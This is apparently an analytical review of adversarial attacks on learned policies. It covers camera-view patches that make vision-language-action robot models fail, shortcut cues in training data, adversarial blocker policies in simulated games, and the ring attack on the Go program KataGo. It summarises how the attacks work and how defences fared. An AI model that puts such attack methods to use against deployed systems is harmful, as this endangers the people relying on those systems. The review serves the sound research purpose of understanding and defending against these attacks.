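Atari agents learn visual features from the game alone, but many current robot policies start from networks pretrained on huge collections of images and text. If those networks contain non-robust features, a policy could inherit them without learning them from its own task. Adversarial patterns in the camera's view make these policies fail. However, there is little evidence that this weakness comes from the pretrained networks, and the predictive cues that researchers have identified are visible to people.

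### From a camera image to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs a movement for a robot. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, describe how this works in OpenVLA, an open-source model that many studies use:

1. Two pretrained image networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, turn the image into a list of vectors. Together they form the *visual encoder*.
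2. The language model Llama 2 reads these vectors along with the words of the instruction.
3. The language model outputs the numbers that define the movement. Three change the position of the robot's hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper.

Each output number falls into one of 256 bins. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007. A changed output can therefore be as harmless as a switch between two equally good moves in Pong, so counting failed tasks is more informative than counting changed outputs.

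OpenVLA learned to act by imitation. For each recorded image *o*ₜ with instruction *l*, training reduces a loss ℓ that compares the policy's action with the demonstrator's action *a*ₜ:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t \ell\big(\pi(o_t,l),\,a_t\big)$$

The attacks below target OpenVLA, its later variant OpenVLA-OFT, and π0, which outputs continuous movements. All three learned by imitating demonstrations, in which each recorded image comes with an action to copy. That makes imitation closer to image classification than reinforcement learning is. Because the models learned this way, their failures provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

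A robot policy inherits a non-robust feature only if the encoder has it before robot training and keeps it afterwards, and the language model uses it to choose actions. It is unclear whether the encoders have such features to begin with. SigLIP learned to match pictures with text, and DINOv2 learned without labels. In the image experiments, Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels than to ordinary classifiers.

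### Patches in the camera's view

Most attacks on these policies place a small, brightly coloured square, called a patch, in the camera's view. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested patches covering about 5% of the image on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four suites.

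| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also have a camera on the robot's wrist, and each camera's view had its own patch. Covering part of the image with random noise did much less damage than the computed patches, so the content of the computed patches matters. Wang and colleagues also tested random patches, which raised OpenVLA's failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%. They avoided covering any objects or the robot, which may explain why their random patches did less harm.

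Wang and colleagues also computed a patch from the original OpenVLA, using recordings of real robots, and tried it on four versions of the model fine-tuned for LIBERO. The most effective patch made these versions fail every attempt, and another raised the average failure rate to 70.7%. On a real robot arm, a patch disrupted more than 43% of 100 trials. Transfer from the original model to the fine-tuned versions is less surprising than transfer between separately trained policies, because the fine-tuned versions started from the original model's weights. In the Atari experiments, Tekgul and Asokan's masks also kept working on an agent after ordinary further training.

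These results do not establish that the policies use non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. A patch changes few pixels, but it can change them completely and visibly. Both groups also noticed that their patches looked like parts of a robot arm. A policy has to locate its arm, so a false arm could mislead it much as the false ball misled the Pong agent. Pasting in an ordinary photograph of a robot arm would be a useful control. If the photograph disrupted the policy nearly as much as a computed patch, the policy's weakness would involve a feature that people also recognise.

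### Is the weakness inherited?

Xu and colleagues computed their patches using only the encoders, not the part of the policy that chooses actions. The patches changed how the encoders represented the image and how well that representation matched the instruction, which was enough to make the robot fail.

They then trained OpenVLA's encoder to give similar outputs with and without a patch, leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. The failure rate fell from 100% to 65.8% with their computed patches and from 46.7% to 27.2% with random ones. Without a patch, it rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Retraining the encoder alone can therefore repair much of the weakness.

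But an encoder's weakness may come from robot training instead of pretraining. Xu and colleagues think that OpenVLA's encoder overfitted to robot arms, because robot datasets are small and an arm appears in nearly every picture. They point out that π0, which trained with wrist cameras from the start, is more robust. This is weak support for their explanation, since π0 differs from the other two policies in many other ways.

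Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, looked for a reason why patches might transfer between policies. They gave two policies the same images and tried to predict one policy's visual features from the other's with a single linear map. The map explained about 65% of the variation. If the map also holds for patched images, with a limited error, then

$$\|\Delta g\|\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}\,\|\Delta z\|-\varepsilon$$

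Here Δ*z* is the change a patch causes in the features of the policy it was computed on, and Δ*g* is the change it causes in the other policy's features. The map multiplies the size of any change by at least σ<sub>min</sub>, and ε is an upper limit on the part of Δ*g* that the map doesn't capture. For example, if σ<sub>min</sub> is 0.5, ‖Δ*z*‖ is 10 and ε is 2, the other policy's features must move by at least 3. If σ<sub>min</sub> is 0.1 instead, the bound is −1, so those features might not move at all.

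Lu and colleagues also report that the most strongly shared directions match almost perfectly, but σ<sub>min</sub> depends on the least shared direction. The map leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so ε could be large. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect some transfer but doesn't guarantee it, and it applies to features rather than actions. A shared linear structure also doesn't show whether the similarity comes from pretraining or from similar robot data.

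The patch design of Lu and colleagues also fits poorly with the idea that non-robust features cause transfer. They aimed the patches at features that survive small perturbations, reasoning that different networks are more likely to share these, and they report consistent transfer across policies, tasks and viewpoints. This transfer may depend on robust features, whereas Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer between classifiers by shared non-robust features.

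Other work suggests that an encoder's weaknesses do not always carry over to the whole model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) studied general vision-language models, which answer questions about images and do not control robots. Different encoders emphasized different parts of the same image, and the parts that mattered most to an encoder were not always the ones the full model used to answer. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes differences in robustness between robot policies to how each policy uses the signal from its vision-language model, rather than to that model itself.

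Changes that make an encoder more robust on one task seem to help on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, trained policies to resist perturbations on some tasks, then added the resulting weight changes to the encoders of policies for other tasks. On a real robot arm with printed patches in view, average success rose from 20.3% to 45.8%. The encoders evidently share some weaknesses across tasks, but these could come from either pretraining or robot training.

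To test inheritance directly, an experimenter would compute the perturbation from the public encoder as it was before any robot training. They would then try it on two policies with the same robot training, one built on that encoder and one built on a different encoder. If the perturbation did much more harm to the first policy, inheritance would be the likely reason. Wang et al., Xu et al. and Lu et al. all computed their patches from networks that had already learned to control robots, so their results cannot establish whether inheritance occurs.

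### New camera angles, lighting and layouts

Ordinary changes to a scene can also make these policies fail. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks after changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates for five of them. The paper lists only one of these five, RIPT-VLA, as using reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
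|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 76.5% |

The camera changes are often large. The camera may move up to twice as far away or rotate around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. As with the rotated Atari screens, a policy trained on only one viewpoint could fail because the image is unfamiliar, whatever features it uses.

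The wrist camera helps a great deal when the main camera moves or the lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of the time. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out both cameras.

The layout test combines two changes: adding objects to the table and moving the target object. Several policies performed well with the extra objects but much worse when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised where the target usually is. That would be a shortcut, but a policy might instead recognise the moved object and lack the skill to reach it in its new place.

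Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes. Its success rate on their full benchmark was 79.5%, compared with 67.9% for a version trained on all four original suites. With a moved camera, the rates were 92.8% and 55.6%. These results, like those from augmented training on simulated control tasks, fit the explanation that the policies fail on unfamiliar images.

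More recent policies are much less fragile overall than OpenVLA, although some kinds of change remain difficult. π0.5, the successor to π0, scores 84.6% on the benchmark in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy, but only 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the layout changes.

### Cues that give the task away

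The clearest evidence that a robot policy can rely on a predictive cue comes from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment with such a cue built into the training data. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations, one that always paired viewpoint A with instruction C and another that always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave the robot instruction D from viewpoint A, it carried out C. The policy followed the viewpoint, which had predicted the task perfectly in training, instead of the instruction. The same kind of conflict between cues would show whether a Pong agent follows the ball or its opponent.

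Xing and colleagues argue that large robot datasets contain many accidental pairings of this kind, because they combine smaller collections from different laboratories. They measure the link between a relevant factor *u*, such as the instruction, and an irrelevant one *v*, such as the viewpoint, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large collections that have no instructions or viewpoints in common, the link is

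$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where *C* adds up the entropies, in bits, of the instructions and viewpoints within each collection. If each collection has only one instruction and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8, and the link falls to 1/3.

This makes variety within each collection look more helpful than it is. Even with four viewpoints per collection, the viewpoint always identifies the collection and so rules out half of the instructions. The viewpoint stops being a clue only when the collections overlap, for instance when both sets of instructions appear with the same viewpoints. Xing and colleagues recommend overlap as well as variety, and their formula for overlapping collections supports this.

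Fei and colleagues found that a whole scene can act as such a cue. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one LIBERO suite without the instruction as with it, so the images must have contained enough information to identify the task. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and policies often performed the original task instead.

Viewpoints and scenes are plainly visible, so these cues are shortcuts rather than non-robust features, although they do meet the usefulness criterion. None of the patch experiments tested whether the patterns in the patches predict the right action in unaltered images.

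Shortcuts may nevertheless explain part of the fragility on LIBERO-Plus. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) trained policies to predict aspects of the future that stay the same when the scene's appearance changes. These policies relied less on shortcuts and succeeded on 69.1% of LIBERO-Plus trials, 11.4 points more than the best alternative in the study. But the training used demonstrations with altered appearances, which could improve robustness even without reducing reliance on shortcuts.

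### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Liu and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned OpenVLA to pick up an object and place it on a plate in simulation. One policy imitated 16,000 demonstrations, the point at which adding more stopped helping. The other imitated only 140 and then learned by trial and error with PPO, an algorithm also used to train Atari agents. This second policy received a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it correctly. The table gives each policy's success rate, averaged over three random seeds, and the share of its normal success rate that remained after each change.

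| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table | 71.9% (0.92 kept) | 84.4% (0.90 kept) |
| Strong texture over objects and robot | 55.7% (0.71) | 63.0% (0.67) |
| Strong texture over whole image | 50.5% (0.65) | 66.7% (0.71) |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% (0.43) | 79.7% (0.85) |
| Object moves during the task | 28.6% (0.37) | 74.5% (0.79) |

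Reinforcement learning gave higher success rates throughout, but visual changes reduced both policies' success rates by about the same proportion. The large difference is in the last two rows. A policy that learns by trial and error often gets into awkward positions and has to recover, while the demonstrations contain few such situations. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the policy better at correcting its movements without making its vision noticeably more robust.

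RIPT-VLA's results on LIBERO-Plus are similar, with a success rate within three percentage points of OpenVLA-OFT's under every change in the table above. Some papers do claim that reinforcement learning improves robustness. *VLA-RFT* (2025) trains a policy in a learned simulator and reports that this makes it more robust. *RobustVLA* (2025) adds training terms that specifically encourage robustness, so its gains need not come from reinforcement learning itself. It also links failures under altered images to how strongly the policy's output responds to small changes in its input, which again measures sensitivity rather than usefulness.

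Even without reinforcement learning, a policy's fragility can evidently depend a great deal on how it is fine-tuned, and not only on the networks it starts from. *RAFT* (2026) first trains small additions to the vision and language parts of a policy on written reasoning about the task, then freezes them while the policy learns from demonstrations. On real robots in unfamiliar conditions, this policy succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 28% for plain imitation. In a simulated test, the policy did worse than plain imitation when the additions were not frozen.

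No published study appears to compare imitation and reinforcement learning in these models under computed perturbations. The textures that Liu and colleagues added are easy to see and were not designed to exploit a particular network. Their reinforcement-learning policy also started from a model that had already been trained to imitate a large collection of robot demonstrations, so a difference under computed perturbations would show only what reinforcement learning changes in such a model, not which features it would produce on its own.

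## Why the image experiments cannot simply be repeated on an agent

The relabelling experiment gave the best evidence that image classifiers use fragile patterns because those patterns help them classify. It requires a correct label for every image, a fixed collection of images, and a test in which every mistake counts the same. An agent that learns by trial and error has none of these. A version should still be possible for policies that learn from recorded play, but it would first need a new definition of what makes a pattern useful.

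### Labels, data and targets

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness by multiplying the feature by the correct label. Nobody has labelled the correct action on each screen of a game, which is why Korkmaz defined sensitivity by lost return. Usefulness, too, has to depend on the return an action produces. The trained network's preferred action cannot replace the label, because a pattern can predict that action perfectly and still be worthless. For example, if a Pong agent has accidentally learned to move down whenever its score is odd, the score predicts the agent's move but gives no information about where the ball will go.

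An agent also gathers its own training data. In the image experiments, "on average" meant an average over a fixed set of photographs. The screens an agent sees depend on how it plays, so an average over screens is undefined until someone specifies which agent played the games.

Relabelling is also impossible in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent picks its own actions and there is no list of them to relabel. An experimenter could perturb every screen during training so that the faint patterns always pointed to a bad action. But this would be a kind of adversarial training, because the agent would learn from its rewards to ignore the patterns, or even to do the opposite of what they used to indicate.

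Q-learning adds a further complication because the network helps set its own targets, each of which includes its estimate for the next screen. Suppose a faint pattern makes the network overestimate the value of one screen by 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the target for an action that leads there is too high by 0.495, and if the error spreads back ten steps, it is still about 0.45. Any cue that predicts the pattern then helps the network match its targets without earning extra points. Real rewards should eventually correct the error if the agent keeps returning to that screen. Playing on and recording the return is therefore a safer way to measure a cue's usefulness than relying on the network's Q-values.

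Recorded moves for Q-learning are also difficult to relabel. Each record contains a screen, an action, a reward and the next screen. If an experimenter changes "up" to "down" and leaves the rest alone, the record shows the agent returning a ball by moving down when it moved up. A network trained on such records would learn false rules of the game, and its failure would provide little evidence about faint patterns.

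### Harmless mistakes and lasting ones

Accuracy counts all of an agent's mistakes equally, even though some affect the score more than others. Suppose a rally in Pong takes 60 decisions and only the six before the ball arrives matter. A policy that gets only those six wrong is right 90% of the time but loses every point, while one that gets only the other 54 wrong is right 10% of the time and loses no points. A measure of usefulness should give more weight to screens where the agent's choice of action has a larger effect on the score.

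An agent's wrong move can also change every later screen, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same photographs afterwards. If a policy has an independent 1% chance of departing from an expert's choice at each step, the chance that it matches the expert for 500 decisions in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. Many departures do no harm, but some lead to situations that never occur in the expert's games. The robot policies that Liu and colleagues trained by imitation coped badly with such situations. A new policy could therefore learn something true from perturbed screens and still score badly in the game.

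### A definition based on advantage

The label can be replaced by the *advantage* of an action, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of all the actions in that state:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'}Q(s,a')$$

Here *n* is the number of actions, and *Q* is the true expected return under good play, not a network's estimate. Researchers usually weight the average by how often the policy takes each action, but a plain average keeps the example below simple.

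The following definition is a proposal made here for illustration and does not come from the literature. Let *f* be a feature of the screen, rescaled so that it averages 0 and has a variance of 1 over the states that some policy μ visits. The feature is *useful* for action *a* if it correlates with the advantage of *a*, so that for some ρ above 0

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[A(s,a)\,f(s)\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

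It is also *non-robust* if perturbations δ from a permitted set Δ can reverse the correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}A(s,a)\,f(s+\delta)\Big]<0$$

The advantage depends on the true state *s* because the perturbation does not change the game. States where all actions are equally good have an advantage of zero, so they contribute nothing. The black border also contributes nothing, because its brightness never varies and so cannot correlate with anything.

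For example, suppose Pong had only the actions "up" and "down", and the screen showed a faint afterimage of the ball's position a moment earlier, 1/255 brighter than the background. Let *f* be +1 if the afterimage is above the paddle and −1 if it is below, calculated from the difference in brightness between the two places. The afterimage is above the paddle as often as it is below.

In half of the states, the ball is moving away and both actions have an advantage of zero. In the other half, the ball is approaching, and the correct action has a Q-value of 0.6 and the wrong one has −0.4. The average of these two values is 0.1, so "up" has an advantage of +0.5 if the ball is above the paddle and −0.5 if it is below.

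When the opponent plays a flat shot, the afterimage is on the same side as the ball 90% of the time. The product of advantage and feature then averages 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 while the ball approaches, and 0.2 over all states, so the afterimage is useful. An attacker who can change each pixel by 1/255 can darken one place and brighten the other, which changes the feature *f* by 2. This lowers the average over all states from 0.2 to −0.3, so the afterimage is also non-robust. The ball's position, coded as +1 or −1, has a usefulness of 0.25, which stays the same under attack because the ball is too bright for the attacker to hide.

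Suppose steep shots usually carry the ball past the paddle's height, so the afterimage is on the wrong side 90% of the time. A better player forces the opponent into more steep shots and so sees different states.

| Whose games supply the states | Share of flat shots | Usefulness of the afterimage for "up" | Usefulness of the ball's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Intermediate player | 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 |
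| Expert | 20% | −0.12 | 0.25 |

Within one game, the same pattern is a sign to move up when the beginner is playing, means nothing when the intermediate player is, and is a weak sign to move down when the expert is. Anyone who claims that an agent has learned a non-robust feature therefore has to specify which policy supplied the states. The agent's own final policy is a natural choice, but its states could miss patterns that the agent picked up early in training, when it still played like a beginner.

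In an Atari game, an experimenter could estimate the advantage by replaying saved states with different actions, as suggested earlier for Korkmaz's directions. The definition still has the loophole that Goh found in the original, because a feature can satisfy the definition even if its useful part is robust and its fragile part predicts nothing. Closing this loophole requires an experiment, as it did for classifiers.

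### The relabelling test for an agent

Imitation learning makes such an experiment possible because it trains on a fixed list of screens and actions. The test could work like this:

1. Train an agent in the normal way and record unaltered screens from its games. Keep only the screens where one action is much better than another.
2. Give each screen a wrong target action by a fixed rule, such as "down" wherever "up" is right and the reverse.
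3. Compute a perturbation of at most 1/255 per pixel that makes the agent's network prefer the target action.
4. Store the perturbed screen with the target action, as if an expert had chosen it.
5. Train a new network to imitate these choices.
6. Let the new network play the unmodified game, without any perturbations, and compare its score with that of random play.

A network that learned only from the visible objects would move away from the ball. If the trained network played well instead, it must have learned from faint patterns that also occur on ordinary screens. This would correspond to the result for the fixed-rule set of images.

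The selection in the first step matters because, on a screen where no action is clearly best, the target action may be as good as the original. The new label would then not be wrong, and the network could learn to play properly from features people can see. The rule also has to swap the effects of actions, not just the buttons, because several buttons in Pong do the same thing. As with the rotated screens, a game other than Pong would be better, because random play in Pong already scores close to the minimum.

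A low score would be hard to interpret without a control, because mistakes accumulate during play. The control could be a second network trained on the same screens without perturbations and with the correct actions. If it also played badly, the recorded screens would be too few or too narrow for the test to work. The experimenter could also measure how often the network trained on perturbed screens picks the better action on unaltered recorded screens, giving more weight to screens where the choice matters more. Mistakes would not accumulate in this measure.

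For agents, the control with an adversarially trained network would use SA-DDQN. In some states, SA-DDQN's action is certified not to change under any perturbation of up to 1/255 per pixel. The control would need larger perturbations there, and a fair comparison would use the same larger size for the standard agent.

A version of the experiment for Q-values could use *policy distillation*, in which a new network learns to reproduce another network's outputs. The new network would learn the Q-values that the original assigns to perturbed screens, so the training data would contain no false rewards or next screens.

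No published study of policies trained by imitation appears to have run this test, though one may exist in the literature on policy distillation or on *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains on recorded play without further practice. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* had most of what the test needs, including several kinds of imitation policy, camera images of 84 by 84 pixels and computed perturbations. But it measured whether the perturbations disrupted other policies, not whether a new policy could learn from them. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies tampering with the demonstrations that a policy imitates, a similar procedure with a different aim.

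### A blocker that never stands up

Agents can also fail when nobody alters their input. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied games between two simulated robots. Each agent receives a list of numbers instead of an image, giving the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.

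The agents had practised against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and used PPO to train a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker could affect what the runner observed only by moving its own body. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never learned to stand up, and the runner fell over without the two touching.

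To find out why, Gleave and colleagues held the runner's input for the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The table shows how often the runner won.

| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the opponent's position | 53% | 14% |
| Opponent's position frozen | 22% | 99% |

This result comes closer to demonstrating a useful but fragile cue than any of the perturbation experiments on Atari agents. Seeing the opponent's position seems to help the runner in ordinary play, but against the adversarial blocker, the runner does far better when it can't see that position. Extra information would never hurt an ideal agent, because the agent could always ignore it.

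The fall from 53% to 22% may overstate how useful the blocker's position is, because the frozen value wrongly indicates that the blocker is still where it started. A runner trained from the beginning without this information would be a fairer comparison.

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the runner loses to the adversarial blocker, though it might explain the failures on rotated Atari screens. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activations in the runner's network during normal play. Under this model, the activations were only slightly less likely against the adversarial blocker than against the random one, so two almost equally unfamiliar opponents had very different effects. In a penalty shootout called Kick and Defend, however, the random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games,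 so unfamiliarity may matter more there.

When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against a mixture of normal and adversarial blockers, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. Citing Ilyas and colleagues, they suggest that the original runner may have used features that helped against normal opponents but were easy to manipulate. The normal blocker's higher win rate fits the argument that robustness reduces performance, but the runner may simply have lost some of its old skill during the extra training. A runner trained further against the adversary alone forgot how to play against the normal blocker.

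New adversaries beat the retrained runners at least as often as before, but they do it by lying on the ground and tripping the runners. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra training did protect the runners against being confused by their opponent's position.

The opponent's position is not a non-robust feature in the sense used for images, because a blocker lying on the ground is a large and obvious change, and human players watch their opponents too. It is also unclear which aspect of the position makes the runner fall. This game had only one trained runner, so the adversary could be exploiting a fault of that particular network, like Nakkiran's bugs. Results differed between networks in a sumo game with three separately trained agents. One fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle a kneeling adversary, but adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games against the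 other two.

Adversaries won much less often in sumo between four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis that an agent is more vulnerable if its opponent controls more of its inputs. However, four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could explain the result too.

### Ring-shaped groups in Go

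The robots in these games were not especially skilled, so their failures might only reflect poor play. Go is a better test because the best programs are far stronger than any human. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. An empty point next to a connected group of stones is called a *liberty*, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

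In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked robot policies.) They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple rule against such passes stopped it completely.

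They then trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, which found a more serious weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's stones. KataGo's stones form a ring, with the adversary's stones inside and outside it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them, and the adversary captures it. The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the rule about passing.

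| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary that beats it loses to human amateurs. For most of a game the adversary wins, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

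One member of the team, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without help from a computer. The adversary also won 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but remarkable for such a weak player. People have since used the method to beat several other programs, so the weakness isn't specific to one network's weights.

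*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a proposal by KataGo's developer that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, the network might count liberties by passing a running total from each stone to the next. The total would be correct at the end of a chain of stones, but around a ring it would return to where it started, and the network might count the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties might then appear to have six, and KataGo would not defend it.

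If this is right, the count is useful by the advantage definition in states from KataGo's own games, where large rings in danger are rare, but it favours the wrong move in the states that the adversary creates. The beginner's and the expert's Pong games differ in the same way, since a cue that works in the states one policy reaches misleads in the states the other reaches.

Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ only by the stone that completes the ring. The activations in KataGo's network were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results link the weakness to the ring much more directly than a saliency map could, but they do not establish that those channels count liberties.

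The condition about bounded perturbations is hard to apply to Go. The smallest possible change to a position is to alter one of the board's 361 points, but a single stone can decide which side wins, so the best move may also change. Tseng and colleagues therefore use other standards of robustness, such as whether a program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, and how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats it.

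### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of practice games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these networks and tested two more defences. In one, they alternately trained an adversary and retrained KataGo for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, a design that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The table shows the success of new adversaries that use some form of the ring attack.

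| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence probably helped, but none removed the weakness. The original adversary had won 97.3% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds, for instance, an adversary trained separately from those rounds won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, but it won 81% when KataGo used 512.

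In the alternating training, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games, given enough search. The next adversary could then win by changing the ring's size, its position or the group inside it. To a human player, these variations are subtle and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings instead of the danger they have in common.

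The transformer's losses count against the view that convolution causes the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The result does not rule out miscounting, because a transformer could also learn a faulty count. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only faces opponents that play as it does is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

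Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that does not involve rings. One new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by creating a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network's input marks moves forbidden for this reason, and the network had trained under the same rule.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". This is almost the reverse of the explanation that Ilyas and colleagues gave for classifiers, in which networks learn useful patterns that people do not use. Both explanations could apply if a program without a general concept of a ring depends on a cruder rule that works in nearly every game. That rule would be a shortcut, though the position that defeats it is visible on the board.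 An experimenter could test for the faulty count by adding and removing liberties while keeping the ring intact, and checking whether KataGo's estimated chance of winning changes as it would if the program counted liberties twice.
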